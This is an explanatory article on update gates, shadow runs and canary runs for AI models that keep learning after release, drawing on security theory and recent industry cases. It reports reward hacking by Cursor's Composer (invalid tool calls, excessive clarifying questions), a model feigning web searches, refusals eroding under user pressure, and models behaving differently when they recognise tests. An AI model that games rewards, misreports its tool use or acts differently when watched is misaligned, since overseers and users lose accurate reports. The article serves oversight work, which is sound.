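# Update gates that separate learning from serving in deployed AI systems

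## Frozen weights, learning in service and why tests go out of date

An update gate is a control on AI systems that keep learning after their release. A training process may compute new versions of a model from the data its users generate, but none enters general service until it has passed a set of tests, carries a digital signature and has the approval of the people responsible. The gate is needed because a safety test examines a model at one moment, and a model that keeps learning changes after the test.

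### Weights, checkpoints and serving

A large language model is mostly a very large set of numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news explainer, describes a network of simple units in which every connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Learning, in this technical sense, is a change in the weights. A checkpoint is a saved, fixed copy of all the weights. Engineers can test a checkpoint today and load exactly the same numbers a year later.

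Serving, also called inference, is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The serving machines load a checkpoint and compute each answer from the user's text and the weights. This process has to read the weights but doesn't need to change them. The served weights are the parameters being used to answer requests at a given moment.

A company can change a product a good deal while its weights stay the same, because a product contains more than its weights. The preprint *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and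 content processing.

According to the same work, developers usually start by collecting data and pre-training a base model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine it in post-training, alternating between training methods and tests until the results meet their specification. After that they build the system around the model, release it, and collect feedback for later improvements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) condenses this into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

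The value of the tests depends on freezing, the step a reader is most likely to overlook. When a government institute tests a model it has received from a developer, its report tells the public something about the product because users get the same model. This is the frozen-weights assumption. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that technical research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) also takes frozen weights for granted. Commercial customers rely on the assumption too, expecting that "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," as Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, puts it in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

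### Changing the weights, looking things up and keeping notes

With continual learning, a model no longer stays fixed after release. A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines this as a model updating its behaviour in response to new observations, without retraining from scratch and usually while trying to retain what it has already learned. The post's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Ordinarily, CodeBot's developers would freeze its weights, test it and release it. Months later, they would use the feedback they had gathered to train a second version, which they would also test before release. With continual learning, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, users are working with weights that no evaluator has examined.

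Learning in service is attractive because a CodeBot whose training ended in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat the same mistake in a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, neural networks' tendency to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new material. Transformer notes that researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago and that modern language models still have the problem.

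Not all writers use "continual learning" to mean a change of weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies the term to any deployed system that turns its own experience into a lasting improvement, whether through stored memories, revised instructions or new weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model receives along with a request. For an update gate, the difference between changing the weights and these other changes is essential.

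Suppose a team wants CodeBot to stop suggesting a certain library. With retrieval, the system searches the team's documents, finds the style guide passage that rules out the library, and gives it to the model along with the programmer's question. With text memory, the system saves a note ("this team does not use library X") and loads it at the start of each session. Both methods change the text the model receives but leave its weights the same. Praise or correction typed into an ordinary chat also changes only the text, and its effect ends with the conversation unless the system stores it. With a weight update, a training process uses the team's corrections to compute new weights, so CodeBot stops suggesting the library even when its input doesn't mention the rule.

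These methods differ most when something goes wrong. An operator who finds a harmful document or note can read it and delete it. A harmful pattern in the weights has no single location to delete, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing it to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. That comparison applies to removing one lesson while keeping the rest. An operator who has kept checkpoints can instead reload an earlier one, but this loses everything the model learned after it.

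Text is easier to inspect than weights, but it does not keep an old test report accurate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay in a series on continual learning, argues that months of accumulated memory are hard to imitate in a test before release, so even an assistant with unchanged weights may behave differently in use. The essay rates the danger as much greater when people cannot read what the updates contain and when updates are unbounded, so that the model can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators examined. Weight updates are usually unreadable and can easily be unbounded. Some researchers therefore propose keeping as much learning as possible in text. *Learning, Fast and Slow* does this by treating optimised context as "fast weights" alongside the slower parameters.

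### How CodeBot's test report expires

Before release, CodeBot's evaluators ask it to write malware, and it refuses. They find that it has a limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, which it offers with suitable warnings, and that the code it writes by default meets accepted security guidelines. CodeBot passes, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative then follows it through six months of learning in service.

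The first change is in what CodeBot can do. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good professional reasons. CodeBot learns from their conversations, and its knowledge of how to exploit software improves without anyone having decided that it should. The finding of "limited ability" was correct in January but is wrong by July, although no one has made an error in the test or attacked the system.

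Refusals can weaken in an equally ordinary way. Some users object when CodeBot refuses, saying they are penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, or developers who want to finish their work. Most of them are telling the truth. If the training process rewards whatever leaves users satisfied, giving way after an objection will usually earn a reward, and over thousands of conversations CodeBot will come to give way sooner. It will also give way sooner to the rare user with bad intentions, even though it learned to do so from honest ones. The network's structure doesn't prevent this, because what CodeBot learned about refusing is stored in the same weights that each update modifies.

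A little notation shows why the individual steps can look harmless. Write θ₀ for the weights that the evaluators tested and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the changes that successive updates make. After n updates users are served by

θₙ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ,

while the test report still concerns θ₀. Every Δ may be too small to alter any test result by itself. Their sum need not be small, particularly when the same pressure (satisfied users, in CodeBot's case) pushes each of them in the same direction.

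CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the post reports no measurements. There is some experimental evidence that updates can weaken refusals, but it is old. AI Engineer recounts that in October 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data and found that both then did worse in assessments of harmful responses. Each experiment involved a single adaptation, so the result does not show that the damage builds up over many updates. Outside researchers also cannot repeat it on OpenAI's current flagship through the company's interface, because *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. The result does show that an update can damage refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. A developer who measures only whether an update made the assistant more useful would miss this damage.

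Incentives are another reason to examine what each update has taught a model, whether or not the model forgets anything. A developer can select post-training data with safety in mind, but data from use comes from whatever jobs customers give the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares a model learning from such data to people who bill by the hour and grow less honest about their time. How often a learning system would change in a similar way is an open question.

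The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns of a problem with continuous testing. If CodeBot learns from all its conversations, it also learns from those with evaluators, and may become better at passing tests than at behaving safely. This problem arises only when testing and learning take place in the same copy of the model. Evaluators can avoid it by testing a saved checkpoint, which stays fixed, and keeping their questions out of the training data. An update gate makes this separation of testing from learning routine.

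### What users were served in late 2026

The most widely used models still had fixed weights. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and it releases any update under a new one. OpenAI also offers snapshots to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change".

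Even when a model's weights are frozen, the name an application calls can be switched to a different model. Google's "latest" alias switches to a new model at each release, with two weeks' notice by email, so an application that calls it will receive different weights without any action by its developer. Changes to the systems around a model can also affect its behaviour. Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences under an unchanged ID. Customers who reach a model only over the internet also have to take the companies' assurances on trust.

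Even when a model's weights are fixed, its use can influence later models. Companies can collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and release it, which is already a slow form of learning from service, with people involved at every stage. In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik treat this dependence on engineers as a basic weakness of present systems (reported in The Indian Express, *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*).

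Some products have made the cycle much shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the code editor Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees whose platform collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it. Its listed clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation. The claims that the models improve and that people keep control of the process come from the start-up itself.

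In one research case, a model edited its own weights without a separate training run. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a set of practice problems in mathematics. The best of its edits raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edits or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every version that a model makes in this way.

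Opinions differ on how soon learning in service will reach the leading models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called it fairly distant in January 2026. Transformer quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting a satisfying solution within the year. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still described fixed snapshots, but it covers only the models the company sells, and its researchers may have learning in service working internally.

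### One update on its way through the gate

Suppose CodeBot's users spend a week correcting its use of a library that has just changed. The system records the corrections, and the learner, a process that computes new weights from data but cannot write to the served weights, uses them to produce an updated set. This set is the candidate, and the approved version still answering users is the incumbent. The operator saves the candidate as a checkpoint and tests it against the incumbent and against an anchor, a fixed reference such as the checkpoint that evaluators originally examined. If the results are good enough, the candidate moves to the next stage, which is called promotion. It runs first as a shadow model, which receives copies of real requests but whose answers reach no user, and then as a canary model, which answers a small share of real requests under observation. Release to everyone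 requires a quorum, meaning that m out of n separate approvers (say, two out of three) must agree. The result is a signed version, a checkpoint whose file hashes (short fingerprints of the files' contents) carry a digital signature, which the serving system checks before it loads the file. This last promotion makes the candidate the served weights. The update gate is the whole route, including its tests and approvals, and it works only if new weights cannot reach the serving system any other way. The update latency is the time between the users' corrections and the new weights entering service for those users. If the gate lets a harmful candidate through, which is called a false acceptance, the operator can return service to an earlier approved version, which is called a rollback.

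## Denying a model write access to the weights it serves

A computer system can grant permission to read stored data (read access) without granting permission to change it (write access). An update gate relies on this distinction. The serving process only reads the weights, and the learner can write to a copy, so an operator can deny both write access to the served weights while the model still answers users and learns from them.

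### Who may read and write what

In a system such as CodeBot, the working copy contains the weights that the learner is changing, and the approved store holds the checkpoints that have passed the gate.

| | Records of use | Working copy | Test data | Approved store | Served weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving process | add | none | none | none | read |
| Learner | read | read, write | none | read | none |
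| Update gate | none | read | read | read, add | replace with a version from the store |

The learner can read the approved store because its training starts from the incumbent. The gate can add a version to the store but never overwrite one, since a rollback needs the earlier version intact. The learner has no access to the test data, because a candidate trained on the answers would pass without being better.

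The working copy keeps changing, so if the gate tested it at noon and released it at one o'clock, the release would include an hour of untested training. The gate therefore takes its own checkpoint of the working copy, then tests and releases that same file. The serving system can check the file's signature when loading it.

Denying a model write access means having the operating system or the storage service refuse the write. An instruction in the model's prompt does not deny access, and neither does training code that happens not to change the served files.

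### From the reference monitor to separation of duty

Tables of this kind go back to the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) took one from Graham and Denning for a plan to let United States Air Force users with different security clearances share a computer. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who was authorized to use the system and could write and run programs on it. A barrier around the machine is useless against such a user, so the system has to control what each program can reach. A learner is in a similar position because it has legitimate access to the company's machines, and strangers supply the data that determine what it computes. Even without malice, a bug in the training code could overwrite the served weights.

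Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He showed that a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

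An update gate can fail if it doesn't control every write to the served weights. If an engineer keeps an emergency script that copies a checkpoint straight onto CodeBot's serving machines, the operator must either remove the script or treat it as part of the gate and examine it just as strictly. The separation also fails if the model can access the credentials the gate uses to write.

The size requirement is harder to meet, because a gate's test suites are large and change often. The operator can still leave the release decision to a short program that releases a file only if the required test results and approvals are on record for exactly that file. Anderson recommended something similar for operating systems. He proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules, which he called the security kernel.

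*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protected subsystems, which closely resemble the approved store. Only certain procedures can reach the data in a protected subsystem, and other programs can call those procedures only at designated entry points. A learner could submit a candidate at such a point without being able to reach the store behind it. The paper's design principles include complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. For served weights, this includes accesses that are easy to forget, such as a server reloading its weights after a crash or a new machine joining the service. Another principle is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so a new training tool starts with no access to the served weights and nobody has to remember to block it.

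Ken Biba's report for the MITRE Corporation, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gives a reason for the particular entries in the table. Biba assigned every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which is roughly a measure of how far one can trust it. He proposed three policies, of which only strict integrity had much lasting influence, according to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture at the University of Texas. Write il(s) for the level of a program s and il(o) for the level of some data o. Under strict integrity,

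s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and
s may write o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

If the served weights have a high integrity level and users' conversations have a low one, the learner must also have a low level because it reads the conversations. It therefore cannot write to the served weights. The serving process cannot write to them either, because it reads whatever users type.

Taken alone, though, Biba's rule would forbid promotion. The gate has to read a candidate, which has a low integrity level because the learner wrote it, and write it to the approved store, which has a high one. The rule bars a program with a high level from reading the candidate and a program with a low level from writing to the store.

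In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) start from business practice, where the main worry is false or corrupted records. They argue that a lattice of levels is not sufficient for integrity, which needs its own mechanisms. Their model allows a certified procedure to take in untrusted data and either convert it into trusted data or reject it, as a gate does with a candidate. They also require separation of duty, so whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. For updates, this means the party that trains a candidate should not also write its tests or release it. The same principle applies to the people who approve a release.

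Unlike business records, weights have no real-world counterpart to be checked against. *Commercial Security*, a text on the University of Cambridge's computer science site, explains that Clark and Wilson thought of a company's data as representing something real, so an auditor can compare a stock list with the stock. A gate can only test the model's behaviour on some inputs, so a pass is much weaker grounds for trust than a stocktake.

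### The argument for keeping untested weights out of service

These texts explain how to keep untested weights away from users. The argument for doing so is that a test is evidence about the particular weights that evaluators examined. If an update bypasses the gate, it changes the served weights, and the evidence no longer applies to what users receive. An operator should therefore serve only weights that have passed. Each step of this argument is open to objection.

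Test results for one set of weights are also evidence about sets close to it. If an update moves every weight by a millionth, January's results are still relevant, and a gate can take account of this by giving very small updates a shorter test. But relying on old results requires a known limit on how far behaviour can move for a given change in the weights, and developers of large language models have no usable limit of that kind. The operator therefore has to measure how the model behaves after an update. CodeBot's small changes, which all pushed in the same direction, show how the error would grow if no one did.

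A safety test that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove that a model is safe, even when its weights never change. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", the experts whom organisations hired to break into their own systems. If a team failed, he wrote, one could conclude only that the security of the system was unknown. A sceptic can therefore say that the argument for denying write access relies too much on tests. The limits of testing lower the value of a pass, but they don't favour ungated updates, because a weak test of the weights in use is still better evidence than an equally weak test of different weights.

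Some changes to the weights leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *SoftModel*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Xie (2026) describes networks that grow while in use. Each new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the network's outputs. Old test results remain valid for the enlarged network until the next training step changes those weights. The argument for denying write access therefore applies to updates that train the model, and an operator can exempt a change that provably preserves its outputs.

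The conclusion is the most doubtful step. Suppose researchers discover a security hole in a library that CodeBot's incumbent recommends every day. An untested candidate that avoids the library may well be safer than the approved version. The conclusion follows only if an untested update risks more harm than waiting for a test. This is plausible for a general assistant, which can go wrong in ways unrelated to the library, and an operator who needs to act urgently can filter out the recommendation while the tests run. But the example shows that a passing test result can go out of date even when the weights stay the same, so a gate should retest the incumbent whenever it tests a candidate.

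### SoftModel's working state and committed version

Xie's design does this at every promotion. The model has a working state, in which it can train and grow freely, and a committed version, which answers requests. A separate stream of labelled examples, each with a time stamp, is closed to training. When the operator asks to commit the working state, the system scores both versions on the M most recent of these examples. Call the working state w, the committed version s, the recent examples R and the score Q. The system replaces s with w only if

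Q(w; R) > Q(s; R).

It records both scores. If the working state scores the same or worse, the committed version stays in service and the refusal is logged. In the released software, the score is the share of answers that match the held-out ones, with a tolerance of 0.5 for numeric answers.

Restricting the held-out examples to recent ones keeps the gate from blocking adaptation. If the examples mix an old state of the world with a new one, an outdated incumbent may do well on the old half and an adapted candidate on the new half. Xie notes that the two can tie exactly, and a rule that requires a strictly higher score would then block adaptation permanently.

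Xie claims to guarantee only that no promoted version scored below the version it replaced on the examples used to decide the promotion. He does not claim any limit on forgetting. The score counts only correct answers, so a version of CodeBot that solved more programming problems but refused fewer requests for malware would pass.

There is modest evidence that the gate works. In ten runs on a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, Xie offered the gate only worthless copies of the model. It adopted none of them, and the final results were identical to those of runs with no offers. The runs confirm that the gate rejects candidates with nothing to contribute, but they don't test whether it would reject a candidate that scores well and does harm. The models are also tiny, with weights that take up kilobytes.

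SoftModel separates the two states but does not separate duties as Clark and Wilson's standard requires. Its operator, a large language model using a set of tools, can teach the model, add held-out examples for testing it, and order a rollback. Xie acknowledges this and limits his guarantee to an operator that is honest, though possibly careless. Where honesty is in doubt, he recommends that a separate party supply the held-out examples. He also warns that after many attempts against the same few examples, a candidate will eventually be promoted by luck.

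Rollback is a second way to change which weights are served, and it involves no new test. It can only restore a version that once passed, which limits the danger, but that test result may be long out of date. Xie treats rollback as an operator privilege, and a stricter design would give it to someone other than the teacher.

### Adapters, temporary changes and training inside the serving machines

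SoftModel keeps its two states clearly apart. In other systems it is harder to decide what counts as a served weight. Many developers update a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin matrices A and B, and the model computes with

W + AB

in place of the original matrix W. If W has a million rows and 16 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 4, A has 4 million and B has 64. An operator could truthfully announce that W had not changed since launch while A and B changed every minute, and users' answers with them. The served weights must therefore include every learned parameter that helps to compute the answers. If the operator keeps several approved adapters and a settings file assigns one to each customer, the file needs the same protection, because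 editing it changes which weights a customer gets.

A model might also change its weights during a single request and discard the change afterwards. The self-editing model of Fan, Liu and colleagues came close to this, since every session began from the original weights. Such a system writes to a temporary copy of the weights, so it breaks the separation between learning and serving only when part of the change carries over to a later request. Users do receive answers from weights that no one has tested, but if the starting weights and the update procedure are fixed and nothing survives the request, evaluators can test the whole process, temporary updates included, and their results will apply to the next user as well. Long sessions should still have a limit, since a user could push the temporary weights much further than any test did.

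*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more difficult case, a system called LiveUpdate that trains recommendation models on the machines that serve them. These models predict, for example, whether a user will click on an item, and most of their weights are in large tables with a row of numbers for each user or item. Companies usually train on one group of machines and send the changed weights to another group that serves users. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. The processors in the serving machines at ByteDance, which has a co-author on the paper, never exceed about 20% of their capacity, and LiveUpdate uses the spare capacity for training.

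Each serving machine keeps the last ten minutes of requests and their outcomes in memory. At fixed intervals, a training thread draws a batch from this buffer and computes changes to A and B, leaving the base table W frozen. It writes the new A and B to a cache on the same machine, where the next request reads them. For a recently updated row i, the machine computes W[i] + A[i]B. The machines periodically exchange their changed rows. If several have changed the same row, they keep the version from the highest-numbered machine. Every hour, a full update from the separate training machines limits the drift.

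Fresher weights help a model rank likely clicks above unlikely ones. On a standard measure of this ability, in tests with updates every ten minutes, LiveUpdate scored 0.04–0.24% higher over an hour than the usual method of sending all changed weights. A model with no updates scored 0.19–2.24% lower than the usual method.

LiveUpdate nevertheless has no such separation. The training thread writes the parameters that the serving process reads, and Yu and colleagues describe no test in between. They do give training and serving separate groups of processor cores, but the purpose is to keep training from slowing down the answers. Between exchanges, different machines hold different versions of A and B, so an evaluator has no single model to test. The hourly update does not restore a tested checkpoint either, because it comes from machines that are also training on new data.

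An operator could add a gate without moving training to separate hardware. The training thread would write to a second copy of A and B that the serving process cannot read, and the gate would swap the copies after a test. This would sacrifice the sub-second updates that Yu and colleagues built the system to provide. An operator might reasonably keep those updates for a model that only ranks videos or advertisements, since such a model can go wrong in few ways and some of them show up in click data within minutes. An assistant that writes code or gives medical advice can go wrong in many more ways.

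### How a model influences its successor without write access

Even if an operator enforces every entry in the table of permissions, the served model still influences the next model, because its answers and users' reactions to them go into the records from which the learner trains. *Integrity*, Purdue University's lecture notes on Biba's report, points out a difference between secrecy and integrity that explains why permissions cannot prevent this. A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. The serving process can do so because it has permission to add to the records of use.

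Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer is a documented example. As Jackson and colleagues explain, developers usually train a coding model in simulated programming environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore trains Composer with real users through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it is rewarded and less likely when it is penalised.

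Each cycle begins when software in the editor turns users' actions into signals. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from conversations with the current checkpoint and condenses users' reactions into rewards. The learner then updates all the weights, producing a new checkpoint. Cursor tests this candidate for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

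The speed has a technical purpose as well as a commercial one. It keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that the data come from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A gate that took a week would leave the learner training on older data.

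Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The improved model's code edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. They measure the model's usefulness and speed but not its safety.

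Composer twice learned to exploit its reward during training. In one case, it came to produce invalid tool calls on difficult tasks. Composer has to issue a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, an attempt with valid calls often led to a penalty, while an invalid call never did. Each penalty made valid attempts on such tasks a little less likely and invalid calls more likely. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

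The other case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it had not written. Training then favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not intervened. Jackson and colleagues say they found the problem through monitoring, and they changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. In both cases, the model needed write access only to its own answers.

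Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will notice them, and each exploit then becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for broken tool calls and missing edits, which annoy users. It is much less persuasive for CodeBot's weakening refusals, because a user who gets the forbidden answer is satisfied and has no reason to report it. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it did not do in either of Cursor's cases.

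An operator cannot close this path with permissions, because the learner must read the records of use to learn from them. Filtering the records and correcting the reward help with faults that someone has already noticed. To catch other faults, the gate needs tests whose questions and scoring rule come from outside the loop. If the gate scored candidates with the reward that trained them, a candidate that had learned to exploit that reward would pass with a high score.

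## Shadow models and canary models

Test questions written in advance cover only the faults their writers thought to look for. Users' requests cover many more, and an operator can try a candidate model on some of them before using it for all of them. The operator only logs a shadow model's answers to copied requests, but people act on a canary model's answers. The name "canary" comes from coal miners, who carried caged canaries because the birds are smaller than people, breathe faster, and so succumbed to dangerous gas first, as Google's *Canarying Releases* recounts.

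### How they differ from other tests and releases

| Method | Source of the requests | Who receives the candidate's answers | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | A fixed set, written or recorded earlier | Evaluators | How the candidate handles known questions |
| Shadow run | Copies of live requests | No user | How its answers differ from the incumbent's on current requests |
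| Canary run | A small share of live requests | The users who sent them | Whether it is noticeably worse in use |
| A/B test | Live requests, often split evenly | Half the users, in an even split | Which version works better for users |
| Blue-green deployment | All live requests, after a switch | Everyone | How results changed from before the switch to after it |

The book-length preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls shadow mode passive, because the existing system still makes every decision, and A/B testing active, because some users get the new version. A canary is also active, and Google describes canarying as effectively A/B testing, since both compare two groups over the same period. But they have different purposes. Cursor ran its A/B test of Composer to measure how much better the new version was. An operator runs a canary to find out whether the candidate is worse,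 and therefore exposes few users and stops as soon as the answer is clear.

Blue-green deployment is mainly a way of switching machines. The operator keeps two complete sets of serving machines, loads the candidate onto the idle set and moves all traffic across, and can switch back just as easily. (Google calls the set in service green, while Amazon Web Services calls it blue in *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*.) After a full switch, the operator can only compare the candidate's results with the incumbent's earlier ones. A switch on a Monday means comparing a working day with a weekend, so a change in how people use CodeBot can look like a fault in its weights. The operator can avoid this problem by moving traffic gradually, which amounts to running a canary on the second set of machines.

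### A shadow run step by step

Suppose CodeBot's operator has a candidate trained on a week of corrections. For each incoming request, the router copies everything the incumbent receives: the conversation so far, the system's instructions, saved notes and retrieved documents. If the copy lacked the notes, the candidate would be answering a different question. The incumbent replies to the user as usual. The candidate processes the copy on separate machines so it can't slow the incumbent's reply, and its output can't reach the user.

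The log stores both answers, the version that produced each one, the time taken, any errors and any tool calls the candidate tried to make. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a single model will often answer the same request in different ways, and a check for identical text would flag almost everything. The operator instead scores each answer on properties that matter. Software can check whether CodeBot's code compiles and passes the project's tests. A second model can judge whether an answer amounts to a refusal, and people can read a sample of the cases where candidate and incumbent disagree. Sending some copies to a second instance of the incumbent shows how much disagreement chance alone produces.

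Because both models answer the same requests, the operator can detect small changes. Suppose the operator copies 100,000 requests, and the two models make the same decision to answer or refuse on 99,400 of them. If the candidate were as willing to refuse as the incumbent, each model would be the only one to refuse about 300 of the other 600, and that number would rarely be off by more than 25. If the candidate answers 400 requests that the incumbent refused, and refuses only 200 that the incumbent answered, it is clearly less willing to refuse, although the overall refusal rate has fallen by just 0.2 percentage points. If each model answered a separate group of 100,000 requests, with a refusal rate near 5%, the operator could barely tell the same fall from chance.

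Shadow runs are most valuable where a wrong answer could injure someone. The preprint *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends them for high-risk uses in clinical software, where staff can assess a language model's accuracy and safety before any patient's care depends on it.

OpenAI has measured how well a method similar to the shadow run predicts a model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a preprint by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), describes the procedure. Evaluators take recorded conversations with an existing model, cut each one off just before a reply and have the candidate write that reply. A grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader counts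 them in real conversations.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, OpenAI could compare the forecasts with an older test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The forecasts were right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real serving system. A live shadow run can use the production software itself, which should remove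 some of those errors.

Real requests also make a test harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, copied requests will show its normal behaviour more accurately than requests written for the test.

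### Users, second turns and tool calls

Users don't see a shadow model's answers, so they can't react to them. Cursor judged Composer partly by how often its edits stayed in users' projects and how often users sent dissatisfied replies, and neither measure is available for a shadow model. Its operator can find out that a candidate asks many more clarifying questions than the incumbent, but not whether programmers find the questions helpful or irritating.

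The copied messages also stop matching the candidate's replies after the first turn of a conversation. Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot how to read a file. The incumbent suggests a function, while the candidate asks which version of the library the programmer uses. The programmer, who saw only the incumbent's suggestion, replies that the function gives an error, which doesn't answer the candidate's question.

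The usual remedy is to replace the candidate's replies with the incumbent's before each new turn, so that the candidate always continues the real conversation. This can still reveal some faults that depend on earlier turns, such as giving way when a user objects to the incumbent's refusal. But the operator never sees where the candidate's own answers would have led over ten turns. Williams and colleagues also simulated only a single turn, and report that simulating more did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early trials. Those trials concerned the rates of misbehaviours that OpenAI already tracked in chat, so they are weak evidence about long programming sessions.

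Agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, pose a more serious problem. If a user tells CodeBot to publish a package and email the customers, a shadow model with working tools would publish the package again and email every customer a second time. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system might start charging real credit cards. Williams and colleagues point out that letting the candidate act on live systems would also defeat the purpose of the test, because the candidate could leak data or damage files during the test.

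An operator can stop the shadow run at the first tool call that would change something, but then learns nothing about the rest of the task. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A second model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The trial used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees for which the full state of the code was available. Sessions that depend on a customer's private systems would be harder to reproduce.

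A shadow run can make the candidate model look faster than it is. If the candidate shares a cache (a store of recent results) with the incumbent, the result it needs will often already be there. Google mentions this as a reason to be careful with copied traffic.

### A canary run step by step

A canary run begins by assigning users to models. CodeBot's router could use each account name and the name of the run to compute a number between 0 and 9,999, and send accounts with numbers below 100 to the candidate. This selects a random 1% of users, keeps each user on the same model throughout the run, and picks different people for the next run. The router should not assign each request separately, because one conversation could then switch back and forth between models. Google notes that an answer from the canary can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control, the part of the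 service still running the old version. Programmers also edit each other's code, so CodeBot's operator should assign everyone on a team to the same model.

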